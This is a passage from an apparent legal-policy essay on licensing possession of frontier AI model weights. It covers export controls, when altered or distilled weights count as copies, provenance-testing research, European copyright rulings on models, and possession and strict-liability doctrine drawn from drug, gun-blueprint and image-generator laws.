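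The objectors seem to have the stronger legal case, at least under the published guidance. Whether access counts as an export also affects how useful export law could be as a model for a possession licence. If it does, the government can restrict people who will never hold a copy, while someone who already has the weights at home and shares them with no foreigner needs no licence.

### Licensing without a licensing law

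The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the government has created one in practice. Anthropic could not offer its models to foreigners without permission, and it restored one model first to customers the government had approved. OpenAI also agreed to a government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of partners whose identities it shared with the government.

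The label is fair in one important sense, because a developer that expects such a letter has good reason to ask the government before a release, even if no statute requires it. OpenAI announced its limits exactly two weeks after Anthropic received the letter. Its cooperation was formally voluntary, but it very likely took the letter into account.

An ordinary licensing system has an application procedure and published criteria, and it applies to everyone who does the licensed activity. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks and named one developer. OpenAI called its own arrangement a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process. The government seems able to stop a release, but it may not have a system for approving one. This could be worse for companies than a licensing law, because they cannot find out in advance what they have to do. Mayer Brown suggests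 that the bureau could publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know what was restricted.

Anthropic held its weights lawfully throughout, and neither letter required it to have a licence to keep them. The letters restricted whom it could give access to. The removal of ECCN 4E091 did not repeal the powers cited in the first letter, so the department could issue a similar letter again. A letter at least notifies the company it binds, but if a government changed a possession rule just as suddenly, some holders would be breaking the law before they heard about the change.

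## What counts as a copy of licensed weights

Suppose the Singaporean company in the export example obtains a licence to possess Heron, its model with 400 billion weights. Its engineers will convert, compress and fine-tune the file, and each change could raise the question of whether the result is still Heron. If the law requires a licence for every model above a certain amount of training computation, the altered file still needs one, and the only doubt is whether the existing licence covers it. A broad definition of a copy therefore mostly helps licence holders under such a law. If the law instead lists particular models, a broad definition helps prosecutors, because a file that no longer counts as Heron may need no licence at all.

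### From an identical file to a distilled model

An identical file contains the same numbers in the same order, so the model has the same abilities. Renaming the file or moving it to another disk doesn't change the numbers or the model's abilities.

Converting weights to another format rearranges the file without changing the values or the model's abilities. Engineers do this routinely because different programs for running models use different layouts. A conversion can double the size of the file by storing each 16-bit number in 32 bits, without adding any information.

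Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so converting from one to the other means rounding nearly every weight. The file shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size, and nobody can recover the exact original values from it. Models generally keep most of their abilities at 8 bits and lose a little more at 4. Below that, the losses tend to grow quickly.

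Fine-tuning can also change every weight, usually by small amounts, but its effect on abilities is harder to predict. A model fine-tuned on legal contracts may get better at drafting them and worse at chemistry. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and save the changes in a much smaller file, called an adapter, which doesn't work without them. In 2023, the developers of Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA model, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, because Meta's terms restricted sharing of the originals. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add these differences to its weights to get Vicuna.

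A merge combines two models, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights, so that weights of 0.20 and 0.30 become 0.25. Averaging works best when both models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, and the result may have some of the skills of each. Averaging two unrelated models usually produces a useless model, because weights in the same position have different functions in each.

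Developers often split a large model into many files. A single file contains exact copies of some of the weights but cannot run as a model by itself. However, engineers can remove some layers from a network without ruining it, so a person with 19 of Heron's 20 files might have most of what a thief would want.

Encryption turns the whole file into data that looks random. The holder can't use any of the model's abilities without the key, but can use the key to recover every weight exactly.

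A distilled student model has its own weights, often far fewer than the teacher's. None of them comes from the teacher's file, even when the student has learned much of the teacher's ability.

### Identity, descent and capability

The simplest legal test is whether a file is identical to the licensed one. This is easy to apply and gives holders a clear answer, but it covers far too few copies. If a thief took Heron and changed one of its 400 billion weights very slightly, the model would work as before but would no longer count as a copy. The test would also leave the licensed company's own quantised version outside its licence.

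Under a test of descent, the second model counts as a copy if someone made it from the first. This covers the thief's altered file, but it covers too much if "made from" includes learning from a model's answers. If a university trained a small model from scratch on web text that included answers from Heron posted by its users, the result would count as a descendant of Heron, even if nobody at the university had ever held Heron's weights or known that its answers were in the data. Counting only descent from weights would solve this problem, but it would leave out people who distil a model deliberately.

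Even this narrower test has to settle how much weights can change and still count as a copy. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill tied each weights permit to a specific set of weights and required a new application after a substantial change, while the withdrawn export rule measured the extra computation used in fine-tuning. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), defines "model" to include fine-tuned derivatives and makes whoever fine-tunes a model the developer of the result. It is a transparency proposal and would not license anyone, but if a possession law copied its definition, a customer who fine-tuned Heron would probably need its own licence, even for a trivial change.

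Under a capability test, a second model counts as a copy if it can do what the licensed model can. This test is closest to the reason for having a licence, but it identifies copies poorly. If a rival company trained its own model from scratch and matched Heron on every benchmark, the rival's model would count as a copy of Heron. The state may well want to license both models, but the rival has copied nothing. The test could also miss a stolen copy that someone had compressed until it performed badly.

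The tests give these results for the files described above:

| Second file | Identical file? | Descended from Heron's weights? | Same abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New format | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quantised to 4 bits | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Fine-tuned | No | Yes | Varies |
| Merge with another model | No | In part | Varies |
| One fragment | No | Yes | No |
| Encrypted, without the key | No | Yes | No |
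| Distilled student | No | No | In part |

Britain's offence of possessing an image-generator depends on purpose, so it applies whichever model the offender started from and avoids the question of what counts as a copy. That approach would not work for general-purpose frontier models.

The best main test for frontier weights is probably whether a model descends from licensed weights, with descendants exempt if they are too weak to matter. Someone who cut Heron down to a small program for sorting hospital letters would then not need a frontier licence. A distilled model would need one only if it was powerful enough to count as a frontier model itself. This leaves a gap for distilled models just below the threshold, but closing it would mean asking every developer to trace where its training text came from.

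### Recognising a copy

An investigator can check for exact copies with a hash, a string that a program calculates from the contents of a file (64 characters with the common SHA-256 method). Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. An authority could publish the hashes of all licensed models without revealing anything useful about the weights.

British border officers already search devices for known files in a similar way. According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the police database of child abuse images holds millions of unique files, and a scan can check a phone or laptop for them in about 15 seconds. The scan cannot find an image that is not in the database. A search for weights by hash would have a worse version of this problem, because engineers change the format of weights for ordinary reasons and every conversion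 produces a new hash.

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of descent that survive changes to the file. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to test whether two models started from the same random numbers by comparing their weights. The units in a layer of a neural network can swap places without affecting the model's behaviour, as long as their connections move with them. The main test shuffles the first model's units in this way and compares the shuffled versions with the second model. If the models are unrelated, units in the same position have no special connection, so the shuffled versions should match the second model about as well as the original does. The probability that the original of an unrelated model would match better than all of 99 shuffled versions is 1 in 100. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly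 identified every related pair, including some in which one model had been extensively fine-tuned.

A second test in the same paper does not require both models to have the same structure, and it can find individual parts of one model that were taken from another. For example, it identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This could help with merges and fragments. However, a match shows only that the models are related. If Heron and the suspect file were both fine-tuned from a third, published model, they would match although neither came from the other.

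These tests need both sets of weights, but an investigator who can only send questions to a suspect model has to rely on its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models. If the suspect's answers matched the possible parent's significantly more often than they matched those of the unrelated models, the researchers classified the suspect as a descendant. In trials with more than 600 models, 90–95% of the models they classified as descendants were descendants, and they found 80–90% of all the descendants.

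*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether one model was derived from another. A model tends to remember text from late in its training better than text from early on, and traces of this pattern remain after fine-tuning. The test checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the developer's later training examples than to the earlier ones. In trials on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less for all but six. The method produces much stronger evidence than comparing the models' answers, but it works only if the developer shuffled the training data and kept a record of the order. A licence could require the developer to keep that record.

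The error rates matter more in a broad search than when police already have a suspect. Suppose an authority checks 10,000 models, of which 50 descend from Heron, with a test that finds 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will find 45 descendants and flag about 100 unrelated models, so most of the people it investigates will have done nothing wrong. The trials by Nikolić and colleagues do not show what proportion of accusations would be correct in such a search, because descendants were much more common in their samples.

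The models in the two studies based on answers were also small by frontier standards, with at most 12 billion weights. A determined person can alter a model to weaken or defeat such tests, although some tests resist particular alterations. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a file is not a copy. A positive result from the answers alone seems enough to justify an investigation, but a criminal court should also want a comparison of the weights.

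### Whether a model contains its training works

A related question in copyright law is whether a model contains copies of the works in its training data. In November 2025, an English court and a German court answered it differently within days of each other.

In the English case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the United Kingdom. It argued instead that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy", meaning the model. Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its photographs. It argued that copying photographs to make the weights was enough.

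The High Court decided that an infringing copy does not have to be a physical object, so a file in cloud storage can be one. But something must have contained a copy at some point to be an infringing copy. The judge relied on an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. In the judge's view, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a photograph. One expert had pointed out that the training dataset took up about 220 terabytes and an early version of the weights only 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less.

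The same judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. The permission ruling, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), calls the issue a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, so the High Court's reading may be overturned.

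In the German case, GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won in the Munich Regional Court (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The models could produce the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court compared these outputs with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, which counts as reproduction under German law. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the court's view that the details of how memorisation works "can remain open".

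OpenAI argued that no identifiable set of data in the model corresponds to a particular song. According to the judgment, LG München I (2025), OpenAI explained that the probability of a given sequence of words is determined only when the model processes a prompt. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*. German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work.

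In July 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. It held that a stored work is a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared memorisation to JPEG and MP3 compression, which discards some detail to save space. That decision was also open to appeal.

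The Suno ruling is probably not the direct contradiction of the English one that The Freelance takes it to be. Experts in the English case agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise some images, but Getty had no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's. GEMA could show the court that the models output its songs. An English court with similar evidence might have found that there was a copy.

### What the rulings mean for copies of the weights

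All these cases concern a song or a photograph inside a model. None decided when one model is a copy of another, and none concerned a public licence. A court could find that Heron contains no copyrighted songs and still find that a file on a stranger's server is a copy of Heron. Whether anyone owns copyright in the weights themselves is a separate question.

The most relevant findings in the English judgment are ones the judge made in case the main ruling was wrong. People in the United Kingdom had downloaded Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and the High Court accepted that each download brought a copy of the model into the country. Customers of Stability's hosted service received no copy, because the model ran on servers abroad. A possession licence would need the same distinction, or everyone who used a frontier model through an API would need a licence.

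Getty lost because a model trained on photographs is not a copy of them if it never stored them. By the same logic, a student model distilled from Heron's answers is not a copy of Heron. The argument does not help someone who fine-tunes Heron, since fine-tuning starts with a complete copy. But it is unclear how long the changed file would remain a copy, because the judge also said that an article stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains one.

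The Munich rulings give some support for treating a quantised file as a copy, because the court cared more about what comes out of a model than about how the model stores it. Quantisation resembles JPEG compression in discarding detail to save space, but people can still recognise the original in a compressed photograph, while a quantised model does not reproduce Heron's original weights. It mainly preserves the original model's behaviour, and a rival model could behave similarly without being a copy.

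According to Taylor Wessing, the US court in *Kadrey v Meta*, a copyright case about model training, did not analyse whether the model's weights were copies.

These are civil cases about laws that protect authors, and the English judge read the words broadly partly for that reason. A criminal court may be less willing to read "copy" so broadly when the defendant could go to prison. A legislature that wants an offence to cover quantised, fine-tuned or merged versions of a model should therefore say so in the statute.

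## When a person possesses a file

Once a court has decided that a file is a copy of Heron, it has to decide who possesses the file. Several people may possess it at once. For example, a company may rent the server that stores it, a cloud provider may own the server, and an administrator may have the password.

Criminal law generally treats possession as control of a thing and some knowledge of it. For a file, control is the practical ability to open, copy, move or use it, or to decide who else can. The holder usually only has to know that they have the file. It is a separate question of fault whether the prosecution should also have to prove that the holder knew about the model's size or the missing licence.

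### Knowing about the box and knowing what is in it

The leading English case on possessing the contents of a container is *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, which the House of Lords decided in 1968 (reported in 1969). Police stopped Warner's van and found two boxes. One contained bottles of scent, which he sold as a sideline, and the other about 20,000 amphetamine tablets. He said he had assumed that both contained scent. The Lords upheld his conviction for possessing the drug, and most of them thought the prosecution did not have to prove that he knew what the tablets were. But they accepted that people do not possess something they don't know they have, such as a packet that a stranger slips into their bag.

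Later courts have often relied on Lord Pearce's speech in the case. In his view, someone who knows he has tablets but thinks they are aspirin still possesses heroin if the tablets are heroin, because he is wrong only about their quality. Someone with a closed box normally possesses its contents too, but he may not if they are completely different in kind from what he believed and he had no reasonable chance to look inside. An employee or carrier with no right to open the box could also escape liability if he had no reason to suspect what it held.

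An engineer who downloads a large archive is in much the same position as Warner. If she believes it contains hospital scans but it contains Heron, she can argue that the contents are different in kind from what she thought she had. If she believes it contains a small language model, she is wrong only about the quality of the contents, so she possesses Heron. On this reasoning, a mistake about the legal threshold does not prevent possession, and any excuse has to come from another part of the offence.

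Lord Pearce's exception works better for boxes than for model weights, because the engineer could not learn how much computation went into training the model by opening Heron's files. A court should therefore consider more than whether she had a chance to look.

In *R v Okoro* (2018), a case about indecent images, the Court of Appeal took a similar approach to digital files. The prosecution had to prove that the defendant could access the images and knew he had an image or group of images. It did not have to prove he knew what they showed, because Parliament had provided separate defences for people who had not looked. By that standard, someone who knowingly downloads a file possesses it before opening it.

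### Rented servers, caches and deleted files

A London company that rents a server in Iceland and uploads Heron to it can copy, run or erase the weights whenever it likes, so it controls them even though it doesn't own the server. The border matters more for enforcement, since British police cannot simply seize a disk in Iceland.

The British government already treats storing some images in the cloud as possession. New offences of possessing certain kinds of pornography began in England and Wales on November 6, 2026, and IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reports that the Ministry of Justice counts files in cloud accounts as possessed. *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), by the law firm PCB Byrne, describes possession under these offences as "control or custody" of the images.

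Software also makes copies without being asked. A web browser keeps recently viewed pictures in a cache, a temporary store that lets pages load faster. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court decided that a man did not possess indecent images in a cache that he did not know existed. Similarly, common tools for running open-weight models save the weights in a cache folder when a program first loads a model, and leave them there after the program closes. An engineer who tried a model once may not know that she still has a copy.

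The file's size would weaken a person's claim not to have known it was there. Heron's 400 billion weights take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is more than many laptops can hold. A person whose disk suddenly fills up has good reason to find out why. On a university's shared computing system, though, a file of that size could sit unnoticed in somebody's cache for years.

The main English authority on deleted files is *R v Porter* (2006). Police found thousands of indecent images of children on the defendant's hard disks, but he had deleted many of them and emptied the recycle bin. He had no software for recovering them, and some could be recovered only with forensic tools that the public could not get. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on possession. It held that a person who cannot retrieve a deleted image no longer has custody or control of it, and that a jury should consider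 the defendant's knowledge and skills when deciding whether he could retrieve it.

Two people with identical disks can therefore differ in whether they possess a deleted file. A systems engineer who deletes Heron from her laptop but has recovery software she knows how to use probably still possesses it, while a sales manager who deletes it and doesn't know how to recover it probably does not. If the company also keeps a backup that either of them can restore, deleting the laptop copy has little effect on whether they possess it.

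*Porter* is a fair rule for deciding whether to punish someone, but less suitable for deciding whether weights are safe. The sales manager could sell the laptop to a buyer who knows how to recover the file. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets a higher standard for court orders that will require offenders to delete intimate images, counting data as deleted only if it is irrecoverable. A licensing authority would probably want that standard when a licence ends, even if a criminal court continued to apply *Porter*.

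### Hosts, employees and customers

A cloud provider has a great deal of physical control over its customers' files, because it owns the disks, can disconnect them, and can often read them. But it may store billions of files without knowing what any particular one contains. It is like Lord Pearce's carrier, who has the box but no right to open it. If the customer has encrypted Heron and kept the key, the provider can destroy the weights but cannot use them.

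Leaving providers to rely on a 1968 case about drugs would be unwise. If merely storing an unlicensed copy could make a provider a criminal, the provider would have to inspect everything its customers uploaded or refuse to store large encrypted files. A specific exemption for providers is better, as long as it excludes companies that themselves offer the model to the public. Such a company chose the weights and runs them for its own business, so it is a holder like any other.

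Employees are harder to classify. Under an older tradition in English law, a shop assistant has mere custody of the goods while the shopkeeper possesses them. This distinction works reasonably well for an employee who can only start and stop a model on the company's servers, but badly for an administrator whose password lets her copy all 800 gigabytes of weights to her own disk, because she has as much practical control as anyone in the company.

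The administrator should count as possessing the weights, and the company's licence should cover her while she is doing her job. If she takes a copy home, it falls outside the licence and she commits the offence. A former employee whose account the company forgot to close could still download Heron, but she should not count as possessing it unless she knows that the account works. The better rule would also require her to have used the account since leaving. Without these limits, the company's carelessness could make her an offender.

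Someone who only sends questions to Heron and receives answers does not possess the weights, however often she uses the model, because she cannot copy or move the file.

Possession is harder to judge when the weights are on a sealed machine. A hospital might keep a server on which the developer has installed an encrypted copy of Heron, so that patients' records never leave the building. The hospital can unplug the server or throw it away, but its staff can't extract the weights. A thief who stole the server and broke the encryption would have them. A licence for the site makes sense because the building's security matters, even though the hospital has little control over the file.

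### The British offence on image-generators

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which will criminalise possessing child abuse image-generators, does not yet appear to be in force. Ministers set the starting date by regulation and have been bringing the Act into force in stages. Neither IBTimes UK nor PCB Byrne lists section 72 among the offences that took effect in November. The matching offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland also had no starting date as of August.

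The offence covers possessing, making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply an image-generator, and its definition of "thing" includes a service as well as programs and data. Including services makes sense for suppliers, who may rent out an image-generator without giving anyone a copy. What possessing a service means is less clear, and a prosecutor might argue that a paying subscriber possesses one. A law on frontier weights should leave the word "service" out of its possession offence, because otherwise the offence could apply to ordinary API customers.

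The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that offenders train off-the-shelf models on large amounts of abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. It also says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The section has no exemption for developers as such, so their protection depends on the phrase "made or adapted". A developer whose general image model could produce illegal pictures has not made it for that use. However, the holder's own purpose is not part of the offence, so a person who keeps an offender's model out of curiosity also commits the offence unless a defence applies.

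The defendant has to prove those defences. Besides innocent ignorance and unsolicited receipt, they cover people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, members of the intelligence agencies, and people working for Ofcom, the communications regulator, on its online safety duties. The Act provides no general defence of legitimate reason, although it provides one for the pornography offences that began in November. A university researcher who wanted to study image generators would have to get permission or show that the work helped to prevent or detect crime.

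An internet company commits no offence by carrying a user's data across a network, making temporary copies to speed up its delivery, or unknowingly storing a user's file. The storage exemption does not apply if the user was acting under the company's authority or control, so it would not cover a file that the company's own engineer uploaded. If a company commits the offence with a director's or manager's consent or connivance, that person is also guilty.

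The storage exemption depends on what the company knows and does not require it to search. The same rule would suit frontier weights, but the provider would find it harder to know that a file was illegal. An image generator made for child abuse is illegal for nearly everyone to possess. With Heron, the provider would need to know whether the customer had a licence, and a competitor might complain mistakenly. A public register of licences would make the duty much more reasonable. Blocking access would be a better first step than deletion because the provider could reverse it.

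### Permission to test image-generators

The minister's power to permit testing is the closest British law comes to a licence for holding a model. It took effect on June 29, 2026, before the offence did. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies faced serious legal risk if they tested their own models, because a successful test would produce an illegal image. The government planned to let technology firms and child safety charities test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

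Regulations can attach conditions and fees to each authorisation and allow it to be suspended or withdrawn. They can also make it an offence to break the conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty. The maximum sentence of five years still applies to people who possess an image-generator without a defence.

A licence for frontier weights could use the same arrangement. A licensed company that missed a security inspection would pay a fine, while someone who bought a stolen copy would face the more serious charge. For this to work, the law has to specify whether a breach of conditions also ends the licence's protection. If it does, the company that missed its inspection also becomes an unlicensed holder, and the lower penalty does little to protect it from the more serious charge.

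### Blueprints for printed guns

The Australian state of New South Wales prohibits people from possessing a digital blueprint for making a firearm on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine, unless they have a licence or permit that allows them to manufacture that firearm. The *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015* added this offence to the state's firearms law as section 51F. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

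The Act extends possession in two directions. A person possesses a blueprint if they possess a computer or storage device that contains it. They also possess it if they control a blueprint on somebody else's computer, in New South Wales or elsewhere. The first part is very broad, because it does not mention control of the file or knowledge of it. Section 51G then provides defences for people who can prove one of these things:

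- They did not know that they possessed the blueprint and could not reasonably have been expected to know.
- They received it without asking and took reasonable steps to get rid of it as soon as they knew what it was.
- Their conduct helped to enforce the law or administer justice and went no further than that required.
- They needed it for research, or it assisted research, that the Attorney General had approved in writing, and they complied with the conditions.

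If a law on frontier weights copied the New South Wales definition, it would cover more people than the ordinary test of control and knowledge:

| Holder | Ordinary test | New South Wales definition |
|---|---|---|
| Company renting a server abroad | Possesses | Possesses |
| Engineer with a cache she does not know about | Does not possess | Probably possesses, but may have a defence |
| Person who deleted the file and cannot recover it | Does not possess | Unclear, since the disk may still contain it |
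| Person who knowingly downloaded the file but never opened it | Possesses | Possesses |
| Cloud provider unaware of the file | Probably does not possess | Probably possesses, but may have a defence |
| Administrator who can copy the file | Possesses | Possesses |
| Hospital with a sealed server | Doubtful | Possesses |
| Customer who receives only answers | Does not possess | Does not possess |

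The broader definition puts the cloud provider at the most risk. Neither section 51F nor section 51G contains an exemption for hosts, so unless another law protected the provider, it would have to prove that it could not reasonably have known about the file. That burden may be tolerable for blueprints, which are a small part of what providers store, but it would be much worse for companies whose main business is storing and running AI models.

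The penalties in New South Wales are also odd. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Firearms and prohibited weapons offences*, a sentencing guide for judges, making an ordinary firearm without a licence carries up to 10 years and possessing one up to 5. Possessing a blueprint for the same firearm carries up to 14. That maximum makes more sense for pistols and prohibited firearms, since possessing one also carries up to 14 years and making one up to 20. The lower courts deal with blueprint charges unless the prosecutor chooses otherwise. The guide cites dozens of decisions about guns but none about section 51F, so judges seem to have had few occasions to explain what possessing a blueprint means.

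### South Australia's version

South Australia took longer to act. In 2023, South Australia Police consulted the public on a similar offence, noting that it was illegal to print a gun without a licence but legal to keep the blueprint. Police wanted to intervene before anyone printed a weapon, and had already found criminals with both blueprints and printed guns. The state government introduced its bill in October 2025. South Australian Hansard's *Firearms (Digital Blueprints for 3D Printing) Amendment Bill* (2025) records that one opposition member supported the bill but asked why Parliament had to pass it in an evening after 19 months of waiting. The offence took effect on January 31, 2026, according to the Adelaide law firm Talon Legal in *3D Firearm Blueprint Files Now Illegal in SA*.

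Section 37A of the state's *Firearms Act 2015* sets maximum sentences of 7, 10 or 15 years for possessing blueprints of firearms or their parts, depending on the type of firearm. These match the penalties for making the item, which avoids the odd result in New South Wales. Possession expressly includes controlling a blueprint in cloud storage. The defences are similar to those in New South Wales, with an additional one for people whose blueprint relates to a firearm they lawfully own or possess.

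The section also covers a person who has a blueprint for only part of a firearm. If they could combine that part with others they have, or could make from other blueprints they have, the law classifies the blueprint by the firearm they could assemble. They cannot get a lower maximum sentence by arguing that each file should be considered separately.

Talon Legal expects arguments about cached files, shared folders and automatic downloads. The firm also says the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the item existed. That would be the usual rule for possession, but it is hard to reconcile with section 37A, which requires defendants to prove that they did not know they had the blueprint. If the prosecution had to prove knowledge, this defence would be almost redundant. The courts may still prefer the firm's reading, because the alternative is to presume that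 everyone knows what is on their devices.

Under amendments described in South Australian Hansard, a police officer who reasonably suspects that a device holds evidence of the blueprint offence can also ask a magistrate to order someone to help unlock it. Police investigating stolen weights would probably need a similar power for encrypted files.

### Applying these rules to frontier weights

The blueprint offences are a better model for frontier weights than the British offence on image-generators. Whether a person can lawfully possess a gun blueprint often depends on whether they have a licence. But a blueprint has one main use, while Heron can write contracts, check software and translate letters. Many more people would have an ordinary reason to want a copy, so the exemptions would have to be much broader.

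Under a narrower part of the British Act, it has been an offence since June 2026 to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people, but not to possess one. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the subject's consent. The same approach to AI models would put duties on developers and distributors, as most of the American proposals do, and none on holders.

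The best argument for going further comes from Australian gun cases. In *R v Cromarty*, which the Judicial Commission's guide discusses, the court held that a law against keeping several unregistered firearms also applied to people with no criminal purpose, because thieves might steal a poorly protected collection and sell it. An honest laboratory that holds private frontier weights and has bad security presents the same kind of risk. The argument does not apply to weights that anyone can download, since a thief gains nothing by stealing them.

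South Australia's defence for lawful gun owners would be a poor fit for model weights, although it looks convenient for licensed companies. A gun owner who keeps the blueprint for a gun she already has adds little to the danger, but a company that leaves a second copy of Heron on an unprotected server gives thieves an easier target, even if its main copy is secure.

The rule about combining parts would be more useful. A defendant who holds several files of a split model might argue that each is harmless by itself. Under a law on weights, a court could consider all the files a person controls together and decide whether they would make a working model, or one that an engineer could easily repair. The law would still not cover two people who each kept half of Heron and planned to combine the halves later, unless the prosecution could prove a conspiracy.

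Under the Australian laws, a person with a licence to manufacture a firearm needs no separate permission for its blueprint. A training licence could likewise cover the resulting weights, which would avoid the delay between permits that the 2024 American bill risked. A training licence would not help a university wanting to study a model it had not trained. The Australian laws give researchers only a defence, which requires prior official approval. Singapore's law is closer to a true possession licence. A bill that its Parliament passed in January 2021 made it illegal to own digital blueprints of guns or major gun parts without a licence, according to the trade publication 3DPrint.com's *New Singapore Law Criminalizes Possession of Blueprints for 3D Printing Guns*.

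For frontier weights, the definition of possession should probably require that the person knows the file is there and can copy the weights or run them without someone else's permission. This would cover the company with a server in Iceland and the administrator with full access, but not the API customer or the engineer with a forgotten cache. It would also exclude the hospital with the sealed server, so the developer's licence would have to include the hospital's building as an approved site.

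A possession offence can also apply to files that people obtained lawfully before the offence existed. The British government treats possession of the newly prohibited pornography as a continuing act, so anyone who kept old files after November 6 could commit an offence. The Ministry of Justice published its guidance on those parts of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* three weeks earlier. Three weeks may be enough to delete files from a phone, but a company would need longer to find every copy of a model in its backups, caches and former employees' accounts.

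## Strict liability and fault in possession offences

A person who controls a file usually possesses it if they know it is there. A law on unlicensed frontier weights would still have to specify what fault, if any, to require about what the file contains, whether the model meets the legal threshold and whether the person has a licence. American, English and Canadian courts have answered similar questions about weapons, drugs and pollution, but they disagree about how far an innocent mistake should excuse a defendant.

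### Hand grenades

The US National Firearms Act makes it a crime to possess a firearm that is not registered to the holder, and its definition of a firearm includes grenades. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a trial court had dismissed charges of possessing unregistered hand grenades, partly because prosecutors had not alleged guilty knowledge. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal.

Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning, divided the offence into three elements:

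1. The defendants possessed certain items.
2. The items were hand grenades.
3. The grenades were not registered.

The government had to prove that the defendants knew the first two facts, but not that they were at fault about the third. Brennan therefore thought it unhelpful to ask whether the crime as a whole was one of strict liability.

Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, called the Act a regulatory measure for public safety and reasoned that people would "hardly be surprised to learn" that possessing hand grenades is not innocent. Brennan thought that calling the Act "regulatory" could not determine which elements required proof of fault. He relied instead on earlier decisions about registration and on the kinds of weapon the Act covered, such as machine guns, mines and bazookas. He thought anyone who has a bazooka must expect the government to regulate it.

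The Act's paperwork makes this rule fairer than it may sound. A lawful buyer had to supply fingerprints and a photograph, and the seller had to deliver an approved application with the weapon. Someone who received a grenade without any of this had good reason to suspect that it was unregistered. People who download a model usually go through no such procedure, so its absence gives them no reason to suspect that their copy is unlicensed.

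The US Constitution also limits strict liability. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman with a criminal record who had stayed in Los Angeles without registering as the city required. Being in the city gave her no reason to suspect that she had to register, and nobody had shown that she probably knew. A person who downloaded a model years before a licensing law took effect, and left it on a disk, could make a similar argument.

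### Drugs and acid

The majority in *Freed* relied on *United States v. Balint* (1922), in which the defendants were charged with selling derivatives of opium and coca without an official order form. The U.S. Supreme Court decided that the government did not have to prove they knew what the drugs were. Chief Justice Taft wrote that a dealer had to find out "at his peril" whether the law covered his goods, because Congress would rather risk punishing an innocent seller than risk exposing innocent buyers to the drugs. Taft thought the difficulty of proving knowledge and the seller's opportunity to discover the facts had contributed to this choice.

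Soon after *Freed*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), in which a company was accused of shipping sulphuric acid without describing it as a corrosive liquid on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" violated the regulations. The majority held that the company had to know it was shipping a dangerous acid, but not that the regulation existed. A shipper who honestly believed the containers held distilled water would not be guilty. The majority added that it might be unconstitutional to convict people who deal in pencils, dental floss or paper clips without proof that they knew of the regulation they broke.

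Justice Stewart dissented. He thought prosecutors would easily persuade a court that regular shippers knew the rules of their business, even if they denied it. The decision would therefore matter only to a casual shipper, who might send one such package in a lifetime and could now go to prison for a year.

### A converted rifle

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned the same Act as the grenade case but a more ordinary weapon. Officers searching Harold Staples's home found an AR-15, a rifle that normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Somebody had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from the military version, so the rifle could fire continuously and was legally a machine gun. Staples said it had never fired that way while he owned it. The trial judge told the jury that Staples need only have known he had a dangerous device of a kind likely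 to be regulated. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

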